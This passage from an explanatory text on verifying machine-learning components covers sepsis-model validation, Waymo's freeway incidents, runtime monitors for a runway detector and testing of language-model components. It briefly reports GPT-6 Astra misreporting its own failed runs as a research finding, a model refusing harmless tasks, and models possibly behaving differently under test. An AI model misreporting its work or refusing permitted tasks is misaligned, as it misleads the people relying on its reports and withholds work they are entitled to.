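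This problem is called underspecification. The training data and the test don't determine which of several rules the network has learned. The engineers need test images in which the clues point to different answers, because more images from the same airports won't help.

Testers without labels can still look for disagreements between networks, as DeepXplore does. They can train several networks from different starting weights and run them on images from the new airport. If two networks' outlines differ so much on 8 per cent of the images that at most one can be right, their average failure rate across all the images is at least 4 per cent. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the outlines are right, since all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

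Networks with equal scores sometimes perform similarly under new conditions too. In the ImageNet study, classifiers with similar original scores mostly lost similar amounts on the new images. Those images were harder, but they showed the same kinds of objects, so clues that occurred together in the original photographs probably also did in the new ones. Networks are more likely to diverge when a new condition means those clues no longer occur together.

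### Sepsis models at other hospitals

Medical researchers use the term "external validation" for testing a model at an institution that did not help build it. A well-known example is the test of a model that Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, had supplied to hundreds of American hospitals. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes. It was a fairly simple statistical formula, so its problems aren't specific to neural networks.

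*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert level studied, the model flagged 18 per cent of stays but missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis. Only about one in eight alerts was for a patient with sepsis.

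Much of the difference comes from what counted as a correct answer. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but he thinks its definition is not the one that matters to patients. A hospital that wants early warnings needs a model that can detect sepsis before clinicians notice it.

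The model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to a later comparison that the university describes in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across published external validations.

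Epic's second model has held up better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The new model's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, while the old model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 there. However, all four health systems had first adjusted the new model to their own past patients, so the result doesn't show how well it works without that step. Doctors were also already receiving its alerts, which may have influenced whom they tested and treated for sepsis and made the model look more accurate.

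Although the model had a good AUC at every hospital, the hospitals could not share an alert threshold. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could use 37. The chance that a flagged patient has sepsis also depends on how common sepsis is. At Oregon Health & Science University, 6.4 per cent of the patients in the analysis had sepsis, and about one flagged patient in four had it. If the model flagged the same shares of patients with and without sepsis where only 1.8 per cent of patients have it, about one flagged patient in twelve would have sepsis.

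A neural network has also kept its accuracy at new sites. Duke University trained Sepsis Watch on its own patients from 2014 and 2015. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio in 2020 and 2021. Its AUC there was between 0.906 and 0.960, compared with 0.83 to 0.94 in the team's figures for Duke. They used a definition of sepsis they had developed earlier, which avoided the kind of disagreement that affected Epic's first model.

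In the preprint *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, researchers set the alert threshold at each department so that one alert in five was correct. The model then caught 76 per cent of cases at the largest department but only 27 per cent at the small one where its AUC was highest, at 0.960. A hospital should therefore check the measure that its staff will depend on, because a good AUC elsewhere doesn't guarantee a good result on that measure. These results come from old records, and the researchers recommend a silent trial before any hospital chooses a threshold.

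### Waymo's cars on freeways

In November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars met an uncommon situation that their large and favourable safety record did not cover. On 5 November, three of the cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from all freeways in the state from 11 November (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo then stopped all freeway driving, which it had allowed in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

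Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) describes more than a dozen incidents from April onwards in which cars drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and then resumed freeway driving. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more cases of cars in closed lanes after that, between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles and was still working on a remedy at the end of November.

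These incidents are consistent with the low crash rates described earlier. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes, so the incidents didn't add to its crash count, and the crash record could not have revealed them. That record is mostly evidence about ordinary driving on local streets, where closed freeway lanes don't occur. Even a long record of ordinary freeway driving might include few closures, so evidence about how the cars handle closures has to come from driving where they occur.

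The public accounts don't establish whether a neural network failed to recognise the signs, a map was out of date or another part of the software made a bad decision. They also don't show whether the autumn incidents had the same cause as those in spring. But the regulator told KQED that the new incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). So any evidence Waymo had that its fix worked did not hold for all the closures its cars met.

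### Extending a result to a new use

Suppose the operator of the coastal airport wants to use the runway detector. The engineers first compare the two domains line by line, including the definition of a correct answer.

| What they compare | Original test | Coastal airport | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 90% clear, 10% haze | 40% clear, 60% haze | Reweighting |
| Thickness of the haze | A quarter thick | Unknown | Weather records, then finer bins |
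| Runway surface | No snow or ice | Snow on 5% of approaches | New tests, or an exclusion |
| Near end of the runway | Start of the asphalt | Painted threshold | New labels, and probably retraining |

Next the engineers reweight the old results, which takes very little work and may settle the question. If the operator can accept a failure rate of at most 5 per cent, the predicted 6.4 per cent rules out the current detector before any test flight. The engineers could retrain it on more hazy images. If the new version fails on 5 per cent of the original hazy test images and still fails on 1 per cent of the clear ones, the predicted failure rate becomes 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 5% = 3.4%. They need a new test set to establish those two figures.

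The engineers then test the detector in snow, the condition that has changed. By the zero-failure formula, 59 independent snowy approaches without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that the detector fails on fewer than 5 per cent of snowy approaches. Since snow makes up 5 per cent of the mix, it could then add at most a quarter of a percentage point to the overall failure rate. Only 14 approaches without a failure would be needed to limit snow's contribution to one percentage point, but the failure rate in snow itself could then be nearly 20 per cent, which a crew landing in snow would not accept. The engineers should therefore set a separate limit for each new condition.

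A local validation checks whether the comparison missed anything. The company can run the detector on ordinary flights to the airport without showing its output to the crew, then label one random image from each approach. Some general-purpose models might behave differently when they are being tested, but this detector can't. With 250 approaches, the engineers could estimate a failure rate of 3.4 per cent to within a little over two percentage points. If the detector failed on 25 of the 250, or 10 per cent, chance would be unlikely to explain the higher rate. The haze might be thicker than recorded, or the airport might differ in a way the table omits, such as having a paved shoulder beside the runway. The engineers would have to find the cause before relying on the reweighted figures.

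Hospitals can do the same with a silent trial. Waymo takes a similar approach to new areas, with trials on a closed course followed by phased testing on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Such a trial has to last long enough to include the uncommon conditions, or the testers have to create them on purpose, as the closed lanes show.

Until the engineers have finished, they should limit the detector's use to what the evidence covers. At the coastal airport, this might mean allowing it in clear air and thin haze, and switching it off when there is snow on the runway. This works only if someone can tell when the restriction applies. The airport's runway reports would be enough to identify snow, but the crew would need a visibility measurement to tell thin haze from thick. Waymo's restriction was easier to apply because its software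 could already identify freeways. The cars could continue on city streets while the company worked on the closures.

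## Monitoring in operation and re-verifying after changes

The runway detector returns an outline for any image it receives, even one taken at night or over a motorway. Its test results don't apply to such images, and the outline may look perfectly normal. Suppose the detector fails on 1 in 1,000 images within its ODD and on half of the images outside it. If 1 per cent of the images in service come from outside, the overall failure rate is

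0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 50% = 0.6%

This is six times the tested rate, and most of the failures happen in conditions that the company did not claim to cover. Engineers can reduce these failures with a runtime monitor, a separate mechanism that checks during operation whether the system can rely on the component's inputs or outputs. If a monitor blocks 95 per cent of the images from outside the ODD, the failure rate drops to about 0.12 per cent.

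### Checking the operating conditions

The simplest monitor compares measured conditions with the limits in the ODD. For the runway detector, a short program could take the distance and approach angle from satellite navigation, calculate the sun's height from the date, time and place, and read the visibility and runway surface from the airport's reports. If any value is out of range, the program withholds the outline. Dario and colleagues built such a monitor for their own runway detector. It checks six numbers that describe the aircraft's position and attitude. For example, the roll must be no more than 10 degrees to either side.

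Engineers can verify and certify rules like these. Each rule is ordinary code that comes from a written requirement, so traceability and structural coverage work as usual.

The rules need a margin for measurement error. If the satellite position can be wrong by 50 m, the program should accept only measured distances between 350 m and 2,950 m. The sensors must also be independent of the detector. A program that estimated the distance from the width of the outline would get the distance wrong whenever the outline was wrong. Even with good sensors, the monitor can't detect a dirty lens or any other condition that nobody listed or measured.

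### Flagging unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution detection compares each new input with the training data and flags inputs that differ too much, so engineers don't have to list everything that could go wrong. Dario and colleagues used a simple method based on four image properties: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values are. They fitted a curve to the distribution of each property over the training images and set limits that cut off the most extreme values. The monitor flags an image if any property is outside its limits.

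Each added property causes more false alarms. If the limits for each of four independent properties cut off 1 per cent of ordinary images at each end, the monitor flags 1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8 per cent of ordinary images. It can still miss a picture of a motorway in good light, because all four properties may be within their limits.

More elaborate detectors compare what the images show, often using another network. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) reviewed dozens of these methods in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* and found that detectors still have trouble detecting inputs that look similar to the training data but have a different meaning, such as a taxiway that resembles a runway.

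An unfamiliar input isn't necessarily unsafe. One example in the review is a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work just as well under black ceilings, but many detectors would raise an alarm. Ideally, a detector would respond only to differences that matter for the task, but the review lists this as an open challenge.

### Checking whether the output is plausible

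Engineers can also check the output against known facts about the world. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapted a method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect faulty signals. Their network locates the four corners of the runway in the image and estimates the uncertainty σ of each coordinate. The monitor then works as follows:

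1. It looks up the real positions of the corners and finds the aircraft position and attitude that best explain the predicted corners.
2. It calculates where the corners would appear in the image from there.
3. It divides each difference between a predicted and a calculated coordinate by σ, squares the results and adds them up.
4. It rejects the prediction if the total is too large.

The four corners give eight coordinates, and fitting the aircraft's position and attitude to them estimates six parameters. If the estimates of σ are right, the total therefore follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the chance that it exceeds t is e^(−t/2). To get one false alarm per 1,000 images on average, the engineers would set the threshold at 2 × ln 1,000 ≈ 13.8.

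In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No aircraft position fits both the misplaced far end and the correct near corners, so the total was large. When the researchers simulated the same mistake across their validation images, the totals were clearly separated from those for normal predictions. This shows that the monitor can catch one kind of large error, which the researchers had chosen in advance.

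The monitor cannot detect errors that together look like a different aircraft position. For small errors, these make up six of the eight independent ways the coordinates can be wrong. If the network outlines a parallel taxiway the same size as the runway, the four corners fit perfectly and the total is close to zero. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the method gets weaker as the corner errors become more correlated. Engineers could compare the calculated position with satellite navigation, or have the network locate more points. Eight points would give 16 coordinates and leave ten for the check.

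The monitor also depends on the network's own estimates of σ, which could be badly wrong in unfamiliar conditions. The estimates were slightly too small on the validation images, and the researchers suggest increasing them by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use. That would reduce false alarms, but an error would then have to be 1.2 times as large to trigger the monitor.

### Three monitors on one runway detector

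Dario and colleagues (2026) compared three monitors on the same detector, a small version of YOLO. Two were the monitors described above, for operating conditions and for unfamiliar images. The third examines the values just before the network's output layer. The researchers recorded these values for correct detections in the training images, sorted them into groups and drew a box around each group. In operation, the monitor rejects a detection whose values fall outside every box.

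The evaluation used 2,212 simulated images of 79 runways that were not in the detector's training data, and measured three quantities, each as a share of all the images. Safety gain is the share that the detector gets wrong and the monitor rejects. Residual hazard is the share that the detector gets wrong and the monitor accepts. Availability cost is the share that the detector gets right but the monitor rejects.

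| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors roughly halved the residual hazard, but they rejected 40.8 per cent of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have lowered the hazard to 12.0 per cent, which is nearly as good. Among the images the monitors accepted, the detector was still wrong on 17.7 per cent, compared with 20.2 per cent of all images. The monitor of internal values was the most selective. Of the images it rejected, the detector was wrong on 38 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the monitor of operating conditions and 21 per cent for the monitor of unfamiliar images.

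The comparison is a somewhat unfair test of the operating-conditions monitor, which isn't meant to predict errors. A view from just outside the permitted approach looks much like one from just inside, so the detector often handles it correctly. The monitor should still reject that view, because the company has no evidence for those conditions. It would seldom interfere with a landing flown within the limits.

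The monitor of unfamiliar images blocked many more errors on the images altered with noise, blur or fog, but often by rejecting almost every image. Under the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6 per cent of images, and the monitor rejected all images. Under medium fog, the monitor reduced the hazard from 26.1 to 6.2 per cent but also rejected 58.7 per cent of all images even though the detector had got them right. Under medium frosted blur, it reduced the hazard only from 38.6 to 32.7 per cent. The monitor of internal values caught errors on just 4.7 per cent of images under the strongest noise, probably because the noise disturbed the values it relied on.

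Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors reject too many good images to be used in safety-critical systems. More sophisticated monitors may perform much better, since they chose simple ones to illustrate each approach.

### Why most alarms can be false

The share of false alarms depends on how often the aircraft leaves the domain as well as on the quality of the monitor. Suppose 1 per cent of frames lie outside the domain, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of normal frames. Out of 10,000 frames:

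| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Inside the domain | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16 per cent, are correct. If just 1 frame in 10,000 lay outside the domain, about 0.2 per cent of alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at the original rate of out-of-domain frames, the monitor could flag no more than about 1 per cent of normal frames.

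The absence of an alarm is much more informative. Only 5 of the 9,410 unflagged frames, or about 0.05 per cent, lie outside the domain, compared with 1 per cent of all frames. The monitor therefore serves its main purpose well, but it remains to be determined whether the system can tolerate the false alarms.

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor would wrongly flag about 58 of the 1,160 frames in a landing approach. If these were scattered, the guidance code could bridge most of the gaps. Engineers could also have the monitor sound a warning only after three flagged frames in a row. If false alarms were independent, the chance of wrongly flagging any given three consecutive frames would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But consecutive frames look alike, so an unusual runway might set off the monitor throughout the approach. Engineers should therefore also measure false alarms per approach. Hodge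 and colleagues warn that too many false alarms make operators distrust the system, and a crew that has learned to ignore warnings gets little benefit from correct ones.

### Handing over to a simpler function

An alarm helps only if the system can respond to it safely. In a common design, engineers pair the network with a simpler function that they can verify by classical methods, and a switch passes control to that function when the monitor raises an alarm. The safety argument then depends mainly on the monitor, the switch and the simpler function, so engineers can use a network that is harder to verify.

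Hodge and colleagues describe one such design for a learned controller. The switching logic repeatedly calculates which states the system could soon reach, much like the closed-loop proofs described earlier. If any of these states is unsafe, a safety controller takes over. The calculation covers only a short time, so its bounds loosen little.

For the runway detector, the fallback could be radio guidance, or the crew could abandon the landing and climb away. The alarm has to come early enough for either to work. At 70 m/s, the aircraft covers 350 m in the five seconds the crew might need to take over. An alarm at 300 m, the near end of the ODD, would be too late for the crew to take over before landing, so the system might need to start the climb automatically.

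The fallback also has to work in the conditions that trigger the alarm. A hand-written program that finds runway edges in the camera image would be easier to verify than the network, but both would probably fail in fog, whereas radio guidance still works. Hodge and colleagues also describe newer research in which a foundation model, a large general-purpose network, generates a fallback plan during operation. This may suit a robot in a situation that nobody planned for, but the engineers lose the advantage of having verified the fallback beforehand.

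### Verifying the monitor

Engineers must also verify the monitor itself. They can check rules about position or sunlight line by line, but monitors that learn from data are much harder to check, so using one may only move the verification problem. Hodge and colleagues found only limited work on verifying out-of-distribution detectors for safety-critical uses. Few of the papers they reviewed report running times, and even fewer consider the worst case, although a late alarm may be useless.

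A monitor can be much less reliable than the whole system needs to be. If the detector fails on 1 image in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1 in 20 of those failures, only 1 image in 20,000 leads to an undetected failure. If the monitor caught all of 59 randomly sampled detector failures, the zero-failure formula would give 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 20. Collecting that many failures would take about 59,000 images. Engineers can't multiply the detector's failure rate by a monitor miss rate measured on ordinary images, because images that make the detector fail may also make the monitor fail.

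Testing how well a monitor recognises images from outside the domain is harder still. There is no natural mix of such images to sample from, so a catch rate of 95 per cent always refers to a particular collection of images. In the experiment by Dario and colleagues, the same monitor blocked every error under strong noise but less than a sixth of the errors under medium frosted blur. A company can reasonably install a learned monitor as extra protection, but should be cautious about using its catch rate to claim a lower failure rate for the system.

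### Why retraining can break what used to work

Monitoring also shows engineers where the detector needs to improve. Suppose they collect the flagged images, add them to the training set and retrain. The old version failed on 100 of 10,000 test images, and the new one fails on 90. If 60 of the failures are the same, the new version has fixed 40 images and broken 30 that used to work. The average shows only the difference:

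change in failures = newly broken − newly fixed = 30 − 40 = −10

Software engineers call a newly broken case a regression. Regressions are common because retraining can change every weight, and it may improve accuracy on some images while reducing it on others. Engineers can't tell from the new weights which images are affected.

The 30 broken images may also have something in common. If they all come from an airport with 50 images in the test, the detector now fails on at least 60 per cent of the images from that airport, despite its better average. Crews who have learned to trust it there would have no reason to expect this.

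Engineers should therefore compare the two versions image by image, and also by airport and condition. If the new version is right on all 2,995 randomly chosen images that the old version got right, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of such images. The images must be new to both versions. Engineers can also keep a permanent collection of difficult cases, but once they train a version on those cases, its success on them is only weak evidence that it will handle similar ones.

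### Which evidence to renew

How much of the old evidence remains valid depends on what changed.

| Change | What can usually stay | What needs renewing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | ODD, requirements, review of the code that runs the network | Tests, proofs, exhaustive checks, and monitors that use internal values |
| Training data | ODD and requirements, if the task is the same | Checks of the new images and labels, limits for unfamiliar images, and everything in the row above after retraining |
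| Camera | Proofs about a fixed set of pixel values | Evidence that those pixel values match the new camera's images, tests on real images, tolerances in pixels, and limits for unfamiliar images |
| Onboard computer | Test results, if the outputs match closely enough | Comparison of outputs, timing, and proofs or exhaustive checks that depend on rounding |

Engineers can repeat some of the verification quickly. A verifier can run again overnight on new weights, but filming new approaches may take months. A new camera can be more disruptive than it appears. If its constant f is 2,500 pixels instead of 2,000, a 45 m runway at 3 km is 37.5 pixels wide instead of 30, so the same error in pixels corresponds to a smaller distance on the ground.

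The monitors have to change with the detector. If the engineers add hazy images to the training set but keep the old limits, the monitor will keep rejecting haze that the new detector can handle. The boxes around internal values are an even bigger problem, because the same values may mean something else after retraining. Hodge and colleagues likewise recommend updating the network, the out-of-distribution detector and the safety case when the data shifts.

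All this assumes that the engineers know about the change, which they may not if an outside supplier updates the model without telling them.

### Approving updates in advance

Medical device manufacturers normally need new authorisation for changes that could significantly affect safety, which discourages frequent retraining. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets them submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, manufacturers can make the updates it describes without applying again each time. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan include a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact.

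Suppose a company sells a network that detects pneumonia in X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from more hospitals if each new version reaches a stated sensitivity at every hospital in a new test. Training the network to detect lung cancer would require a new application because it would change the intended use. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that changes are exempt from this requirement only if they are made exactly as the plan prescribes.

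The FDA proposed the idea in a 2019 discussion paper, published draft guidance in 2023 and issued a final version in December 2024. According to *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), the most notable difference from the draft was that the guidance's title now covered AI-enabled devices in general, not only those using machine learning. The current version dates from August 2025. It applies to the FDA's main routes to market for medical devices, but its recommendations aren't legally binding.

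In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. It limits the plans to changes that keep the device within its original intended use, and it calls for quantitative, statistically sound acceptance criteria. The manufacturer has to check all the requirements that a change may affect, including those the change was not meant to address, and must have a way to stop any update that fails the criteria. These rules guard against regression, but only in the cases that the requirements and tests cover. Some countries still don't accept such plans, so a manufacturer may be able to release an update in one market while waiting for approval in another.

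Updates that are each acceptable can add up to an unacceptable change. If a plan lets each version be half a percentage point less sensitive than the previous one, ten updates could lower sensitivity by five points. IMDRF suggests comparing each change with the unmodified device and assessing the changes together.

Repeated testing causes a similar problem, because an inadequate version may pass by luck given enough attempts, as in the earlier example of 20 detector versions. The plan should therefore specify how many attempts the manufacturer may make and where the new test data for each will come from.

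## Verifying components built on general-purpose models

A company that builds a product on another company's language model usually can't decide what the model is for or when to retrain it, as the makers of the runway detector can. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, and suppliers sell access to it for almost any task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes one model as suited to "your hardest projects" and another to "everyday work". For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists filling in online forms, organising a calendar, analysing scientific data and testing software.

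No requirements follow from descriptions like these, so whoever builds the product has to define an intended use and gather evidence that the component is fit for it. Besides the model, the component includes the prompt (the text the builder sends with every request), the settings, the surrounding code and any tools the model can call, such as a database search. A builder who rewrites the prompt therefore has a new component, even if the supplier's weights stay the same.

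### From a use statement to a test set

Suppose a company wants to sell software that reads letters from hospital clinics and extracts the patient's drug doses. It writes this use statement for the invented component:

> The component reads a typed English letter from one hospital's adult clinics and lists the name, dose and frequency of every medicine the patient should now be taking. A pharmacist compares the list with the letter before the list enters the patient's record.

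The statement excludes scanned letters, children (whose doses often depend on weight) and any use without the pharmacist. The phrase "should now be taking" is the difficult part, because a letter may mention that the patient took 5 mg until March, takes 10 mg now and stopped another medicine because of a rash. A component that accurately copied every dose in the letter would get this patient's list wrong.

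Unlike the outline of a runway, most of these lists have an exact right answer. The company can therefore write fairly strict requirements:

- If a dose is missing or contradictory, the component flags it for the pharmacist and doesn't guess.
- Every number in the list appears in the letter. Ordinary code can check this on each letter in service, which catches invented doses but not outdated ones.
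- If the model refuses to answer or stops halfway, the software flags the whole letter.
- Fewer than 1 letter in 200 leads to a list with a wrong dose, with 95 per cent confidence.

Errors differ in how much harm they do, so the company and the hospital also agree on a cost for each. They then compare two versions of the prompt on 1,000 medicines:

| Output | Cost of each | Version A | Version B |
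|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 970 | 920 |
| Flagged as unclear | 1 | 0 | 70 |
| Medicine missing | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong dose | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| Total cost | | 2,200 | 590 |

Version B is right less often than version A, but its errors do about a quarter as much harm in total because it flags doses that version A gets wrong. It still isn't good enough, because four wrong doses in 1,000 medicines could affect 2 per cent of letters if each letter contains five medicines.

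For the test set, the company draws letters at random from the past year, and two pharmacists independently write the correct list for each. Each letter counts as one case, since mistakes within a letter tend to occur together. By the zero-failure formula, testing about 600 letters without finding a wrong dose would meet the last requirement. The company also collects difficult letters, such as those with a dose that falls every week, a relative's medicines or the sentence "Please disregard my letter of 3 March". These help the company find faults but don't count towards the failure rate.

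The pharmacists' checking needs testing too. If they catch 90 per cent of wrong doses, an error in 1 letter in 200 becomes an error in 1 record in 2,000. But they may check less carefully once the lists are nearly always right, so the company should plant some errors during a trial and count how many the pharmacists notice.

### Why one run per letter misleads

The runway detector gives practically the same outline every time it receives the same image. A language model usually chooses each next word partly at random, so it may read a letter correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Suppose an early version of the dose extractor gets 97 per cent of letters right in a test with one run per letter. Two very different components could have produced that score:

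| | Every letter has a 3% chance of failing | The same 3% of letters always fail |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single run | 97% | 97% |
| Right on both of two runs | 94% | 97% |
| Right on all of ten runs | 74% | 97% |
| Wrong after a majority vote of three runs | 0.3% | 3% |

The third row comes from 0.97¹⁰ = 0.74. If the hospital runs each letter once, it gets about 30 wrong lists per 1,000 letters whether the errors are random or fixed, but the errors are spread differently across patients. Among patients whose clinic writes a similar letter every month, random errors would affect 1 − 0.97¹² = 31 per cent at least once in a year, while fixed errors would affect the same 3 per cent every month.

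Random and fixed errors also need different remedies. A majority vote over several runs removes most random errors but no fixed ones. To deal with fixed errors, the company has to change the prompt or keep the letters that cause them away from the component. Random errors make a complaint harder to investigate, because a second run of the same letter will probably be correct. Builders can often make a model choose the most likely word every time, but this mostly turns random errors into fixed ones.

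Running the same 1,000 letters twice would be enough to tell the two patterns apart. About 941 letters would be right both times if errors occur independently in each run, and 970 if the same letters always fail. Repeated runs don't replace testing more letters, because if the same letters always fail, running 100 letters ten times each still tests only 100 cases.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on tasks that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The Google researchers wrote 136 families of four prompts. Within a family, the task stays the same but details such as names, order or layout change. They ran each of the 544 prompts six times on 18 models.

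If a model got c of the six runs right, the chance that four runs drawn from the six are all right is

C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A single wrong run lowers this from 1 to 5 ÷ 15, or one third. Multiplying the results for the four prompts gives the family score, which is the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16.

| Model | One try | One prompt, four runs | Four prompts, four runs each |
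|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Average | 96.9% | 95.5% | 85.8% |

Most of the drop from about 97 to 86 per cent comes from adding the other three prompts rather than repeating the same one. The average on one try is 96.9 per cent. If errors were purely random, the family score would be 0.969¹⁶ = 60 per cent. If the same prompts always failed and were scattered among the families, it would be 0.969⁴ = 88 per cent. The leading models are much closer to the second pattern, so a majority vote would help them little. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that failed every time and half from variation between runs.

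Small changes of wording or layout had unpredictable effects on whether the models failed. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family, it usually failed on only one prompt and solved the other three on every run. This was true of 61 to 85 per cent of such families, depending on the model. The dose extractor's developers can build similar families by changing the medicines, the doses and the order of sentences in real letters. They can't rely on a second supplier's model to catch the failures, since in one family 15 of the 18 models failed on the same prompt.

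Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of a group of mostly older models had failed, so the 86 per cent isn't a failure rate for everyday requests. Mistakes about images also made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers. On text alone, the nine best models had family scores of 83 to 97 per cent. A builder who wanted to add scanned letters couldn't rely on those text scores, especially with a small model. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, scored 45 points lower on families with images than on those without.

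Three smaller findings also matter for the dose extractor. In 8 per cent of the wrong runs, the model answered the familiar version of a question and overlooked a changed detail. A dose extractor that did this might replace an unusual dose with the usual one, so the test set needs unusual doses. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6 per cent of runs, although the tasks were harmless. When the researchers lowered the setting for how much Gemini 4 Carbon reasons before answering, its family score fell from 80.5 to 63.1 per cent, so a company that lowers this setting to save money has to test again.

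### Benchmark rank and a particular job

Builders often start by choosing a model that ranks high on public benchmarks, but a high rank doesn't guarantee that the model can do a particular job. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. It also gives models tasks from its own work, and people grade the results by the standard they would apply to an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November 2026 none of six models met that standard, including the two at the top of the index.

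In an earlier round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 per cent of the grading criteria. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this still counts as failing, since someone has to find and fix the remaining faults. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of its experiment's runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was studying.

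The round covered only 11 tasks from one organisation (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so the scores are weak evidence about other jobs. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. A builder needs this kind of evidence, because it concerns one defined task and a stated standard.

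A model that leads an overall ranking can trail on a narrower one. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 on Epoch's overall index, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). A published score may also come from a configuration that customers cannot buy. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5 to 11.5 per cent, then considered reverting it because the higher figure came from a reasoning level not on sale for that model.

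### Does the test measure what its name promises?

Psychologists call this question construct validity. They needed the idea because nobody can directly measure something like personality, or, likewise, a language model's "medical reasoning". *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies several of their checks to benchmarks. Content validity means that the tasks represent all the important parts of the ability. Convergent validity means that the results agree with those from other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity means that they differ from those from tests of other abilities.

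In the simplest mathematical version, each benchmark's score is a multiple of a hidden ability plus an error of its own:

score = a × ability + error

If two benchmarks meant to measure the same ability have unrelated errors, their scores can correlate only because both depend on that ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) therefore looks for benchmarks with the same purpose whose scores agree with each other and differ enough from scores on other benchmarks. Agreement alone is weak evidence that benchmarks measure the intended ability, because their scores would also correlate if they all depended on something else, such as following formatting instructions.

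A benchmark of medical exam questions would probably fail the first check for the dose extractor, because knowing the right treatment for a disease is different from finding what a letter prescribes. The company's own test can also fail if its letters contain only one dose per medicine, because a program could then pass by copying the first number after each medicine's name. The developers could check for this by running such a program on the test. If it scores 95 per cent, the test mostly measures copying, and they need more letters in which a dose has changed.

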